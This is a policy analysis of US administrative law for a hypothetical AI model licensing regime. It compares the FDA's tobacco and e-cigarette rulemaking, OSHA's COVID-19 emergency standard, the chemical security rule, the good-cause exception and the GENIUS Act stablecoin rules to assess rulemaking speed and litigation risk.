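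Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers challenged the rule in a federal court in North Carolina. In 1997, that court held that the FDA could regulate tobacco but not its advertising, and it suspended most of the rest of the rule, but not the ban on sales to minors. The Fourth Circuit ruled against the FDA on everything in 1998, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision 5–4 on March 21, 2000.

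In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), Justice O'Connor was willing to assume that nicotine fitted the definition of a drug, but she objected on the basis of the rest of the statute. It lets the FDA leave a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco kills more than 400,000 Americans a year, so it would have to ban cigarettes if they were devices. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale.

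The FDA had anticipated this problem and argued that a ban would itself be dangerous, because millions of addicted people would go into withdrawal and a black market would supply them with something worse. O'Connor accepted that this might be sensible policy, but held that the statute required the FDA to judge whether a product is safe for the person using it, not whether the public would be worse off without it. Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought that cigarettes fell within the statute's literal words and that it was perverse of the majority to read the statute as forcing the FDA to choose between banning cigarettes and not regulating them at all.

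The FDA's own past statements also weakened its case. Since 1914, the FDA and its predecessor had told Congress that they had no power over tobacco unless the seller made medical claims for it. Congress wrote its six tobacco laws on that understanding, and O'Connor held that Congress had thereby ratified the FDA's position. She did not rely on the bills Congress had rejected, and she accepted that an agency may change its interpretation of a statute.

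O'Connor addressed the importance of the question only at the end of her opinion. In that passage, reprinted in LSU Law Center's *Reading a case closely*, she wrote that judges should hesitate in "extraordinary cases" before treating an unclear statute as a grant of power. She cited a 1986 article by Breyer, which said Congress is more likely to have answered "major questions" itself. She was confident that Congress would not have handed over such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion".

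Later judges treat this passage as the root of the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts took the phrase "extraordinary cases" from it in the opinion striking down the Clean Power Plan, and several of his reasons match those in the tobacco case. In 2000, though, the Court turned to the size of the question after two long arguments, one about the statute and one about later tobacco laws, which could have decided the case on their own.

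Both of those arguments could defeat an AI licensing rule issued under a general product-safety law. Suppose the law lets companies sell only products that are safe to use, and the Commerce Department justifies licensing by finding that every frontier model carries some risk of catastrophe. A developer could reply that the finding, if true, would require the department to ban the models, and that Congress plainly never intended a ban. The department's case would also be weaker if its officials had testified that they had no authority to license AI, and Congress had then relied on that testimony in passing a narrower AI law, such as one on disclosure.

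### The 2009 act and the e-cigarette rule

Congress took more than nine years to respond. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which became law on June 22, 2009, removed the conflict that had defeated the FDA. It bars the FDA from banning cigarettes altogether and replaces the safety test with a test of whether selling a product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must weigh the smokers who might quit against the non-smokers who might start. A company needs authorization for any tobacco product that was not on the market on February 15, 2007, and the FDA must refuse if the company fails to show that the product meets the test.

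For cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, these duties came directly from the act. Section 102 also ordered the FDA to reissue most of the 1996 rule and declared that the reissued rule complied with the APA, so the FDA did not have to take comments again. The agency published the rule in March 2010, nine months after the act passed.

Regulating e-cigarettes took far longer. The act covers other tobacco products only after the FDA issues a regulation "deeming" them subject to it, and it set no deadline for that regulation. The FDA had first tried to treat e-cigarettes as drugs and devices, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that approach in December 2010 for products sold without medical claims. The FDA proposed to deem them tobacco products on April 25, 2014, and published the final rule on May 10, 2016, almost seven years after the act. Most of that time passed before the proposal, as in the GAO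 audit of 16 rules. Meanwhile, the share of high-school students using e-cigarettes rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 13.4 percent in 2014.

Nicopure, an e-cigarette manufacturer, sued on the day the FDA issued the rule, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit Upholds FDA's Deeming Rule* (2019). The district court upheld the rule in 2017. On appeal, Nicopure and an industry group no longer disputed that the FDA could treat e-cigarettes as tobacco products. They argued that the FDA should have created an easier route to approval, since the full process could drive much of the industry out of business. Judge Pillard answered in *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food & Drug Administration* (2019) that their objection was to a requirement set by Congress, because "[t]he premarket approval requirement is in the Act" and the FDA had no power to waive it.

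| | Cigarette rule | E-cigarette rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit authority | none | June 22, 2009 |
| Proposal | August 11, 1995 | April 25, 2014 |
| Final rule | August 28, 1996 | May 10, 2016 |
| Last ruling in the case described here | March 21, 2000 | December 10, 2019 |
| Full months from explicit authority to final rule | – | 82 |
| Full months from proposal to final rule | 12 | 24 |
| Full months from final rule to last ruling | 42 | 43 |
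| Full months from proposal to last ruling | 55 | 67 |
| Result | struck down | upheld |

Explicit authority did not speed up the rulemaking or the lawsuit. The e-cigarette rule took twice as long to write as the cigarette rule, and the FDA spent about three and a half years in court each time, although the first case went through three courts and the second through two. In the second case, the D.C. Circuit took 15 months to decide after the hearing, compared with its typical time of about six months. The results differed, and so did the status of the rules during the lawsuits. Most of the cigarette rule never took effect, while the e-cigarette rule took effect in August 2016 and stayed in force.

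Even so, companies did not need an authorization in practice until much later. The FDA let existing e-cigarettes stay on sale and at first gave their makers about two years to apply. In 2017, it moved the deadline to August 2022. The American Academy of Pediatrics sued, and in July 2019 a federal court in Maryland ordered a deadline of May 2020. The deadline later moved to September 2020, which was 52 months after the final rule and more than 11 years after the act. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in December 2019, the FDA had not yet authorized any e-cigarettes. An AI licensing rule could likewise survive in court before it stops anyone from releasing a model.

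The pediatricians' case also shows that a licence requirement written into a statute limits how lenient the agency can be. If Congress forbade companies to release certain models without a licence and the department kept postponing the deadline, an advocacy group might persuade a court to set one, provided the group could show that the delay harmed it.

### Limits of the comparison

If one justice had voted the other way in the cigarette case, the FDA would have won without explicit authority, and there would be no contrast between the two outcomes to explain. The Supreme Court decided that case, and three appeals judges decided the second. The 1996 rule restricted the sale and advertising of a product that Congress had been legislating about for decades, while the 2016 rule brought a newer and smaller industry into an existing approval system. Congress may also have passed the 2009 act because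 opinion had turned against tobacco, which might have made judges more willing to uphold the 2016 rule.

Both decisions came before Chevron deference ended in 2024, so that change does not distinguish the two cases. The FDA lost the first even though the doctrine favoured agencies. The strongest evidence that the statute mattered is that by 2019 the companies no longer disputed the FDA's basic power over the product, a question that had taken up the whole of the Supreme Court's opinion in 2000.

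The seven years before the e-cigarette rule are a poor guide to how long an agency needs once it has clear authority. The reissued 1996 rule took nine months because Congress had dictated its contents, excused it from the usual procedure and set a date. An AI act would resemble the cigarette provisions if it named the covered models, and the e-cigarette provisions if it left the department to decide later which models to cover.

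### What companies argue now

Companies have kept suing since 2019, mostly with arguments that explicit authority does not settle. One is that Congress gave the agency too much power. In *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a company claimed that the power to deem products subject to the act violated the major questions doctrine. Judge Wilson of the Fifth Circuit held that this was really a nondelegation claim. The major questions doctrine protects against powers that Congress did not mean to give, and nobody doubted that Congress meant to give this one. The nondelegation doctrine stops Congress from deliberately handing over its power to legislate, but it requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Fifth Circuit had already found one in the act in 2020.

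In the 1990s, the companies argued that the advertising limits violated the First Amendment, but the appeals courts never decided that question because the FDA lost on authority. In 2019, Nicopure also raised First Amendment objections, to a ban on free samples and to a provision that makes companies prove to the FDA that a product is safer than others before they market it as safer. Pillard upheld both, holding that handing out samples is not expression. That reasoning would not resolve an AI developer's claim that publishing a model is speech.

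The most persistent disputes concern how the FDA decides applications. In 2021, it denied more than a million applications for flavoured e-cigarettes, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts. It reasoned that because flavours attract teenagers, a company had to show that its flavoured product helped adult smokers quit or switch more than a tobacco-flavoured one would. Many companies had no such evidence and said the FDA's earlier guidance had led them to believe they would not need long-term studies.

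In January 2024, the full Fifth Circuit agreed with two of these companies and called the denials a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside on April 2, 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the justices held that the Fifth Circuit was wrong to find the denials arbitrary and capricious. They sent back the narrower question of whether it mattered that the FDA had not considered the companies' marketing plans. The FDA mostly won, but the decision came more than four years after the application deadline.

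The justices also left open whether the FDA should have taken public comment on its test for flavoured products. On August 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* that it should have. The FDA argued that it had judged each application individually and that agencies may develop standards case by case. But the FDA had already set its approach in internal memoranda, and the judges thought that reviewers had no real freedom to depart from it. The FDA had received applications for more than six million e-cigarette products and approved 45. The court concluded that a standard applied so uniformly was in effect a rule, and it vacated the denials.

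The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion nine days earlier, as Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) reports. The Fifth Circuit has good grounds for saying that a test that binds staff in every case works like a rule. But it also reasoned that an agency can never make binding policy through informal decisions on applications, which is harder to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2025 statement that agencies are generally free to choose between rules and individual decisions.

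The act lets a company sue either in the D.C. Circuit or in its home circuit. NicQuid is based outside the Fifth Circuit but filed there with a Texas vape shop, and the judges allowed it. An AI statute with the same wording would let developers choose their court, as long as they could find a local business that a license refusal also harmed.

Legal challenges have also targeted the FDA's penalties. *Barn-Burned* (Dickos, 2026) describes a Fifth Circuit ruling of June 30, 2026, that the FDA violated a retailer's right to a jury trial by fining it for selling unauthorized products. The ruling leaves the approval requirement intact but makes it harder to enforce.

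A department writing an AI licensing rule could reduce the risk of a case like NicQuid's by putting its actual requirements for approval in the rule. Suppose the rule says only that a model must be "reasonably safe", but an internal memo tells staff to refuse any application without a particular test by an outside laboratory. A court in the Fifth Circuit could set aside a refusal because the public never saw the memo. If the rule named the test, it would take longer to draft, and the department would need another round of notice and comment whenever the test went out of date, which for AI models could be within a year.

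## Emergency rules on workplace vaccination and chemical plant security

An agency can sometimes issue a binding rule without first publishing a formal proposal. In November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued such a rule, which required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested every week. The Supreme Court suspended it 69 days later. The Department of Homeland Security also skipped the formal proposal for its April 2007 rule on chemical plant security, though it chose to take comments on a draft. That rule stayed in force for 16 years. OSHA relied on a general emergency power from 1970, while Congress had specifically instructed Homeland Security to issue its rule six months earlier.

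### Three ways to skip the proposal

Any agency can use the APA's good-cause exception if it briefly explains its reasons in the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) notes that agencies using the exception may also avoid duties under other laws, such as the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which protects small businesses and applies only to rules that an agency must first propose.

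Some statutes, such as OSHA's, give one agency a special emergency power with its own test. Congress can also order an agency to issue a rule without taking comments first. Under the APA, a later statute changes the usual procedure only if it does so "expressly", though courts have accepted statutes that set out a different procedure without mentioning the APA. During the pandemic, Congress explicitly told the Small Business Administration to write the rules for its payroll loans without regard to the APA's notice requirements. Export-control law has its own exemption from those requirements, which could cover a rule on foreign access to AI models.

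An agency that skips the proposal usually issues an interim final rule, which binds companies like any other final rule until the agency replaces it, and often the agency never does. GAO's figures cover 128 major rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal in the twelve years to January 2025, and the table adds detail. Of these, 116 were interim final rules. The other 12 were direct final rules, which an agency withdraws if it receives adverse comments.

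| What the agency did | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited good cause | 82 of 116 | 71% |
| Cited a statute other than the APA | 53 of 116 | 46% |
| Cited another APA exception, such as the one for grants | 17 of 116 | 15% |
| Asked for comments after publication | 115 of 116 | 99% |
| Received comments | 109 of 116 | 94% |
| Later issued a final rule to replace the interim one | 52 of 116 | 45% |
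| Reported expected costs and benefits | 85 of 128 | 66% |

(Some agencies cited more than one ground. Only the last row includes direct final rules.)

The pandemic heavily affects these figures because agencies issued 55 of the rules in response to it, including 30 for the payroll loans. Only 18 of those 55 reported economic effects, compared with 38 of the 41 interim final rules from before the emergency. Many of the 128 rules provided loans, grants or benefits, which few people have a reason to challenge in court. The rules are therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat an interim rule that stopped a company from releasing a product.

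### The vaccinate-or-test rule

The 59 significant standards that OSHA issued through ordinary rulemaking from 1981 to 2010 took almost eight years on average from the start of formal consideration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022). But the 1970 act that created the agency lets it issue an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect on publication. OSHA must find that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. It is then supposed to issue a permanent standard within six months.

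Before the pandemic, OSHA had issued nine emergency standards. Challengers sued over six, and the courts upheld only one of them in full. In 1984, the Fifth Circuit threw out an emergency limit on asbestos. OSHA had estimated that 80 workers would eventually die from six months' exposure, but the court found too little support for that number. It also thought OSHA could have relied more on its existing respirator rules. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until 2021.

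President Biden announced the vaccination plan on September 9, 2021, and OSHA published the standard 57 days later. It applied to employers with at least 100 workers, which together employed about 84 million people. These employers had to require vaccination, but could let workers choose a weekly test and a mask instead.

| Date | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2021 | OSHA publishes the standard, in force at once | 0 |
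| November 6 | Fifth Circuit temporarily suspends it | 1 |
| November 12 | Fifth Circuit reaffirms the stay | 7 |
| November 16 | A random draw sends all the cases to the Sixth Circuit | 11 |
| December 17 | Sixth Circuit lifts the stay, and challengers go to the Supreme Court | 42 |
| January 7, 2022 | Supreme Court hears arguments | 63 |
| January 10 | OSHA's date for starting to penalize violations | 66 |
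| January 13 | Supreme Court grants a stay | 69 |
| January 25 | OSHA announces that it is withdrawing the standard | 81 |

The stay effectively ended the emergency rule, although it was not a final judgment. OSHA kept the text only as a proposal for a permanent rule.

In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), a majority of six Supreme Court justices applied the major questions test and found that the 1970 act did not clearly authorize the rule, because it lets OSHA set workplace safety standards and not "broad public health measures". They did not decide whether COVID-19 was a grave danger or whether the rule was necessary. People catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events, so the majority thought it was an occupational hazard only in some jobs. They said OSHA could have written a narrower rule, for instance for researchers who handle the virus or for especially crowded workplaces. They also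 noted that OSHA had never issued a rule of this kind in its half-century history.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022) recounts the three dissenters' reply that the act does not require a danger to exist only at work. They compared the standard to OSHA's rules on fire and sanitation, which also cover hazards people face elsewhere. The majority answered that a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". That point does not apply to weekly testing and masking, which employers could offer as an alternative but did not have to.

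The government estimated that the standard would save more than 6,500 lives. The states and employers said it would cost billions of dollars and drive hundreds of thousands of people out of their jobs. The majority declined to weigh these harms, saying that such choices belong to elected officials. A court could therefore stay an emergency AI rule, however grave the danger, if it thought the department's statute addressed a different problem.

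On the same day, however, the Court voted five to four to let another vaccination rule take effect. The health department had issued this interim final rule for staff at facilities that receive Medicare and Medicaid money. The majority found that the statute authorized the rule and accepted the department's good-cause claim that vaccinating staff before the winter flu season would save lives.

### The chemical security rule

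Before October 2006, the federal government had no power over security at most chemical plants. The Department of Homeland Security worked with the industry on voluntary improvements, much as the government now does with AI developers. That changed on October 4, when the President signed a spending act for the department. Section 550 required the department to issue "interim final regulations establishing risk-based performance standards for security of chemical facilities" within six months of enactment, according to an advance notice it published that December (Department of Homeland Security, 2006).

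Section 550 also settled much of what the rule would contain. The rule would cover plants that the department judged to present "high levels of security risk". Those plants had to assess their weak points and write a security plan. The department would inspect plants, and could fine those that violated an order and shut down those that did not comply.

The preamble to the Department of Homeland Security's rule, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), explained that the words "interim final regulations" allowed the department to skip notice and comment. The department still released a draft for comment in December 2006, changed several provisions in response, and released the rule on April 2, 2007, two days before the deadline. The Federal Register published the rule on April 9, and it took effect on June 8, eight months after the act. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007),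 a short review dated April 24, found that the department had complied with the applicable requirements.

The rule still lacked a final list of the chemicals, and the quantities of each, that would require a plant to file a first questionnaire. The department took comments on a draft until May 9 and published the final version, the Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), on November 20, more than 13 months after the act. Until then, it could ask plants for the information individually or through a public notice. The equivalent in an AI licensing rule would be the definition of the models that need a licence, which companies would probably contest more than any other part. A department could publish the application procedure within six months and still need another seven to decide who has to apply.

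Congress initially gave the department this authority for three years, extended it repeatedly, then let it expire in July 2023. The department could no longer enforce the rule after that. If Congress authorised an AI licensing rule through a temporary statute, that authority could lapse in the same way, even if courts had upheld the rule.

Homeland Security took 187 days from the signing of the act to publish its rule, about three times as long as OSHA took after the President's announcement. Both were very fast for rules of this size. But OSHA had to persuade judges that a law about workplace hazards covered a disease that also spreads outside work, whereas Congress had specified the industry, the danger and the type of rule for Homeland Security in section 550.

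The cases differ in more than the wording of the statutes. The chemical rule covered some 15,000 plants, according to EHS Today's *Rule Sets Anti-Terrorism Standards for Chemical Facilities*, and affected far fewer people than a medical requirement for 84 million workers. It also let existing plants keep operating while the department reviewed their plans. An AI developer that had to stop work until it received a licence would have a stronger reason to sue than those plants had. The chemical rule shows how quickly an agency can act on a clear instruction. It is weaker evidence that such a rule would survive in court, because it does not appear to have faced a major challenge to its validity.

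### What courts require for good cause

An agency without an instruction like section 550 or a special emergency power usually has to rely on the good cause exception, which courts read narrowly, partly because Congress meant them to. A House committee wrote in 1946 that the exception was not an "escape clause" for agencies to use at will. A 1945 Senate report said that agencies should use such exceptions only in emergencies, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026).

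The APA accepts three kinds of good cause for skipping comment. Comment is "unnecessary" when the agency has no choice about what the rule says, or when the public has little interest in it. Neither would be true of an AI licensing rule. Comment is most often "impracticable" or "contrary to the public interest" when the delay would endanger health or safety, and the agency must document that danger in the rule's record. Courts have also accepted good cause when announcing a rule in advance would lead people to do what the agency wants to prevent.

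A recent dispute over truck drivers' licences involved the last two grounds. On September 29, 2025, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, issued an interim final rule that stopped states from giving commercial licences to most drivers whose permanent home is abroad. FMCSA cited road safety as a reason to skip public comment. The D.C. Circuit suspended the rule 45 days later.

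In the D.C. Circuit's order in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025), two of the three judges used the agency's own evidence against it. The agency had admitted that it lacked sufficient evidence of a link between a driver's home country and safety. Its figures suggested that the foreign drivers at issue held about 5 percent of commercial licences but were involved in only about 0.2 percent of fatal crashes. The judges also found that the agency had probably broken a separate duty to consult the states. An AI statute might require the department issuing the rule to consult another, such as the Defense Department, and a good-cause finding would not excuse it from doing so.

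Judge Henderson dissented, noting that FMCSA had listed "at least" five fatal crashes, so the true share might be higher than 0.2 percent. This is a fair criticism, but it was the agency's job to document the danger, and it had not counted the crashes. Her better argument was that FMCSA had predicted that drivers would rush to get licences before the rule took effect, and had seen new licences nearly double in the month before an earlier deadline. The majority did not discuss this prediction.

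FMCSA did not have to start again after the court stayed its interim rule, because it had asked for comments when it published the rule. It issued the final rule, *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), on February 13, 2026, eleven weeks after the comment period closed. The final rule keeps the interim rule with minor changes. According to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus' amicus brief in *Rivera Lujan v. FMCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit has put the first case on hold while it considers a challenge to the final rule. When an agency takes comments after issuing an interim rule and then issues a new one, courts may dismiss the good-cause challenge as moot or treat the original mistake as harmless. An interim AI rule could therefore save time even if a court suspended it, because it would also serve as the proposal.

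### Good cause and dangerous AI capabilities

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing act, and the Commerce Department is halfway through an ordinary rulemaking. A government laboratory then finds that a model due for release in three weeks can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The department issues an interim final rule that requires a licence to release any model with this ability, publishes as much of the test results as it safely can, and asks for comments. It would have a strong case for good cause, because the danger is specific and documented, a comment period would run past the release date, and the rule covers only models that pose this danger.

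Now suppose there is no such finding. The department spends 14 months drafting a rule for all large models, then skips public comment because AI might cause a catastrophe. A court would probably reject that reason. Seidenfeld (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* that the exception traditionally covered only unforeseen emergencies and rules that advance notice would undermine. Researchers have warned about catastrophic AI risks for years, and Congress would have passed the act because of those risks. With 14 months to write the rule, the department would also have had time for a 60-day comment period.

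Many real cases would fall between these two. For example, experts might predict a capability for 2030, but a company might develop it in 2027. The department could then argue that it foresaw the danger but not the date. That argument would be much weaker if its own staff had warned that the capability might arrive early. If the evidence came from classified tests, the department might also struggle to put enough of it in the record to convince a judge.

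Lin is more optimistic about the exception, arguing in *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation* that it is regulators' most promising way to respond quickly to new technology, which can be hard to undo once entrenched. This worry applies to AI models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them. But AI is always changing quickly, so if speed alone were good cause, the department would never have to take comments on an AI rule. Courts that read the exception narrowly are unlikely to accept that.

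The department could also make Henderson's argument about a rush. If it proposed a licensing rule and took comments for 60 days, a company with a finished model might release it before the rule took effect. The argument is weaker for training, because a company can't prepare a large training run in a few weeks. It is also weaker if Congress has debated the act in public for a year, because companies would already expect the rule. Congress could deal with the problem itself by applying the licence requirement to every model released after the act's date.

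*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recommends that Congress explicitly exempt model licensing from both notice and comment and OIRA review. The department would then not have to prove an emergency, but it would still have to defend its reasoning in court, and it might miss a technical mistake that a commenter would have caught. A compromise based on the chemical rule would have Congress order an interim final rule within six months and the department publish a draft for comment about halfway through.

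## Stablecoin licensing under a one-year deadline

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, requires a licence to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Congress gave agencies a year to write the rules and required notice and comment, whereas it had given Homeland Security six months to write the chemical security rule and let it skip that step. Although the agencies had explicit authority to license this new and quickly changing technology, none of the main rules was final when the year ended, and the broadest came three months late.

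### What the act asked for

The statute itself sets out much of the system. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe, liquid assets for every dollar of stablecoins, publish monthly reports on those reserves, and pay holders no interest. Companies and individuals that break the law can face criminal penalties (Morgan Lewis, *GENIUS Act Implementation*, 2026).

An issuer's ownership determines which of four agencies licenses it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury that charters national banks, licenses the widest range of issuers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and the Federal Reserve license subsidiaries of the institutions they supervise. The Treasury writes rules on money laundering and sanctions. It also sets principles for deciding whether a state's system is "substantially similar" to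 the federal one. A state whose system qualifies may license issuers with up to $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding.

Section 13 required all of these agencies, and the state regulators, to issue their rules within a year "through appropriate notice and comment rulemaking" (quoted in Zaslowsky, 2026, *Tips For Issuers Left In Lurch Without Genius Act Final Rules*). An agency running late would therefore have had trouble citing the deadline as good cause for an interim final rule.

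### What the agencies finished

The Treasury moved first, with an advance notice in September 2025. The table lists the main proposals that followed.

| Agency | Subject | Proposal | Scheduled end of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | Licence applications | December 19, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| NCUA | Licences and investments | February 12, 2026 | April 13 |
| OCC | Full set of standards | March 2 | May 1 |
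| Treasury | Principles for state systems | April 3 | June 2 |
| FDIC | Reserves, capital and other standards | April 10 | June 9 |
| Treasury | Money laundering and sanctions | April 10 | June 9 |
| NCUA | Operations and risk management | May | July 17 |
| Treasury and the four licensing agencies | Checking customers' identity | June | August 21 |
| Federal Reserve | Two proposals for the issuers it supervises | September 24 | – |

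When the deadline arrived on July 18, 2026, the main rule packages from the OCC, FDIC, NCUA and Treasury were still proposals, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026). The Federal Reserve had not yet proposed its own standards, though its chair, Kevin Warsh, had told lawmakers that month that the Fed was "racing" to meet the deadline (Law360, *Fed 'Racing' To Hit Genius Act Rules Deadline, Warsh Says*). The Federal Reserve Board (2026) asked for comments on its two proposals 68 days after the deadline.

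The OCC announced its final rule on October 21, 95 days late. The rule took 460 days, or about 15 months, from the signing of the act: 227 days to publish a proposal, 60 to take comments, and 173 to answer them and finish the rule. The total is roughly half the average that Public Citizen found for economically significant rules, even though Public Citizen began counting later in the process.

Newsroom America's *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the OCC left the provisions on money laundering and sanctions out of its stablecoin rule, for a separate rulemaking with the Treasury, and had yet to announce when it would start accepting applications. On December 1, OCC head Jonathan Gould told a House committee that the rule would take effect on January 18, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed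 Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). It is unclear how many of the other agencies' rules were final by then.

The OCC's rule may also face a court challenge. Yevgeny Shrago of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, argues that the proposal misread the act by excusing national trust banks from limits on what stablecoin issuers may do. If the final rule kept that reading, a court would decide for itself whether it was the best one. If a challenge were filed right after publication and took 17 months, the D.C. Circuit's median, it would end in March 2028, two years and eight months after the act became law.

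### A start date that does not wait for the rules

The act takes effect 18 months after it was signed (January 18, 2027) or 120 days after the federal licensing agencies issue final rules, whichever comes first. If the agencies had issued their rules on June 1, 2026, the act would have applied from September 29. Rules issued after September 20 leave the start date at January 18.

The delay therefore leaves companies less time to prepare. The OCC's rule left them 89 days before the law applies instead of 120. Zaslowsky, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, calculated in July that rules issued in mid-November would leave about 64 days, and rules in mid-December barely a month. He expects small companies to suffer most because they have fewer lawyers and compliance staff. He advises companies to prepare using the text of the act and the proposed rules, which works here because Congress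 decided so much itself.

Getting a licence in time is harder. Under the FDIC's proposal, the agency would have 120 days to decide on a complete application, which would be approved by default if the agency missed that deadline. If the OCC took as long, a company that applied on October 21 could wait until February 18, a month after the law takes effect. The OCC plans to accept waiver requests as well as applications, which could help companies still waiting for a decision when the law takes effect. Congress could also postpone that date, and Zaslowsky wondered whether it would want to if the rules were not ready.

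The fallback clause has a drafting problem too. Zaslowsky says the 120 days run from when the regulators issue "any" final regulations. Read literally, that wording might let one agency start the 120 days for the whole industry by finishing a minor rule, while companies under another agency still had only a proposed rule. The question never arose, because the law is taking effect on the later date. An AI act with a similar clause would need to specify which final rule starts the period.

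### Why the rules were late

The comment periods explain part of the delay. Comments on the NCUA's second proposal closed one day before the July 18 deadline. An FDIC proposal on money laundering stayed open for comment until August 4, and the joint proposal on customers' identity until August 21. No agency could have read and answered those comments by the deadline. The agencies have not fully explained in public why the proposals came so late.

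Shrago's review, *A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*, records that the banking agencies moved at different speeds despite a duty to coordinate. They also worked to match their rules. The FDIC said it had tried to align its standards with the OCC's, and it often copied the OCC's wording. Law360's *FDIC Urged To Align Stablecoin Rules With Other Regulators* reports that banks and technology companies still asked the FDIC to remove the remaining differences. This coordination likely took extra time, but nobody has measured how much.

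Some rules also depended on other unfinished rules. After publishing its main proposal, the OCC had to propose an additional paragraph that referred to the Treasury's pending rule on money laundering. It eventually split off that subject and finished the main rule without it. A department writing an AI licensing rule could do the same if, for example, it was still waiting for the Defense Department on the section about classified testing.

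The states were in a similar position. The Treasury's proposed principles would require them to copy some of the OCC's requirements and treat others as a minimum, but the OCC had not yet decided what those requirements were. New York proposed its own rules in June anyway and may have to revise them. Shrago thinks some other states have probably been waiting for the Treasury, though he doesn't report any state saying so.

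The subject was also large. The OCC's proposal, *Implementing the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2026), fills 102 pages of the Federal Register and asks more than 200 questions. It drew hundreds of comments, including objections that involve large sums of money and take time to answer. The asset manager BlackRock opposed a possible 20 percent cap on reserves held in tokenized form. State regulators objected that most issuers would need only $6 million to $25 million in capital, while state laws can require more than $300 million from the largest.

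Extensions of the comment period probably mattered less. Morgan Lewis noted in April that the agencies could grant them, but neither The Block nor Shrago lists them among the reasons for the delay. An extra 30 days for comments could not explain why the Federal Reserve took 14 months to publish a proposal. Warsh abstained when the board voted to release the joint proposal on customer identification, but connecting his abstention with the wait for the board's own rules would be a guess.

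### Whether deadlines work

Zaslowsky writes that agencies frequently miss statutory deadlines, especially when several must coordinate, but he gives no figures. Older counts support him. In 1985, the Environmental Law Institute and the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that EPA had fully met about 14 percent of the deadlines in environmental statutes. Three years after the Dodd-Frank financial reform passed, the law firm Davis Polk found that agencies had missed more than 60 percent of the rulemaking deadlines that had come due. Both counts involve statutes that required many rules at once, so they may overstate how often an agency misses a deadline for a single rule.

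A missed deadline can still speed up a rule. The OCC was three months late, but it might have taken another year if Congress had set no date. In a 2008 study of deadlines across the federal government, the law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found that deadlines made agencies modestly faster. This effect is hard to isolate because Congress tends to set deadlines for the rules it cares about most, and agencies might hurry those anyway.

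The stablecoin rules suggest that an agency's speed depends at least as much on the agency as on the deadline. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had the same statute and deadline, yet the OCC published its main proposal in under eight months and the Federal Reserve took 14. The OCC's leaders were enthusiastic about the project. Gould called the rule a practical framework for innovation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the act made the country the "crypto capital of the world".

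The e-cigarette rule had no deadline and took almost seven years. But a short deadline seems most realistic when Congress also reduces the agency's work, as it did for the chemical security rule. Congress can do this by writing more of the rule itself or by relaxing the procedure.

### Suing a late agency

The GENIUS Act sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline. The APA lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but this remedy is weak because a missed deadline counts against the agency without deciding the case. Under a test the D.C. Circuit set out in 1984, in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, judges consider how long the delay has lasted, whether Congress set a timetable, whether human health is at stake, and what other work the agency would have to put aside.

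*In re Barr Laboratories* (1991) shows that a court may decline to enforce a statutory deadline. The Food and Drug Administration had 180 days to decide on applications for generic drugs and was taking much longer. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the delay was unlawful but refused to order a faster decision, because that would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue. The Tenth Circuit is stricter and has held that once an agency misses a firm statutory deadline, a court must order it to act. Even then, the court can only set a new deadline and can't tell the agency what the rule should say.

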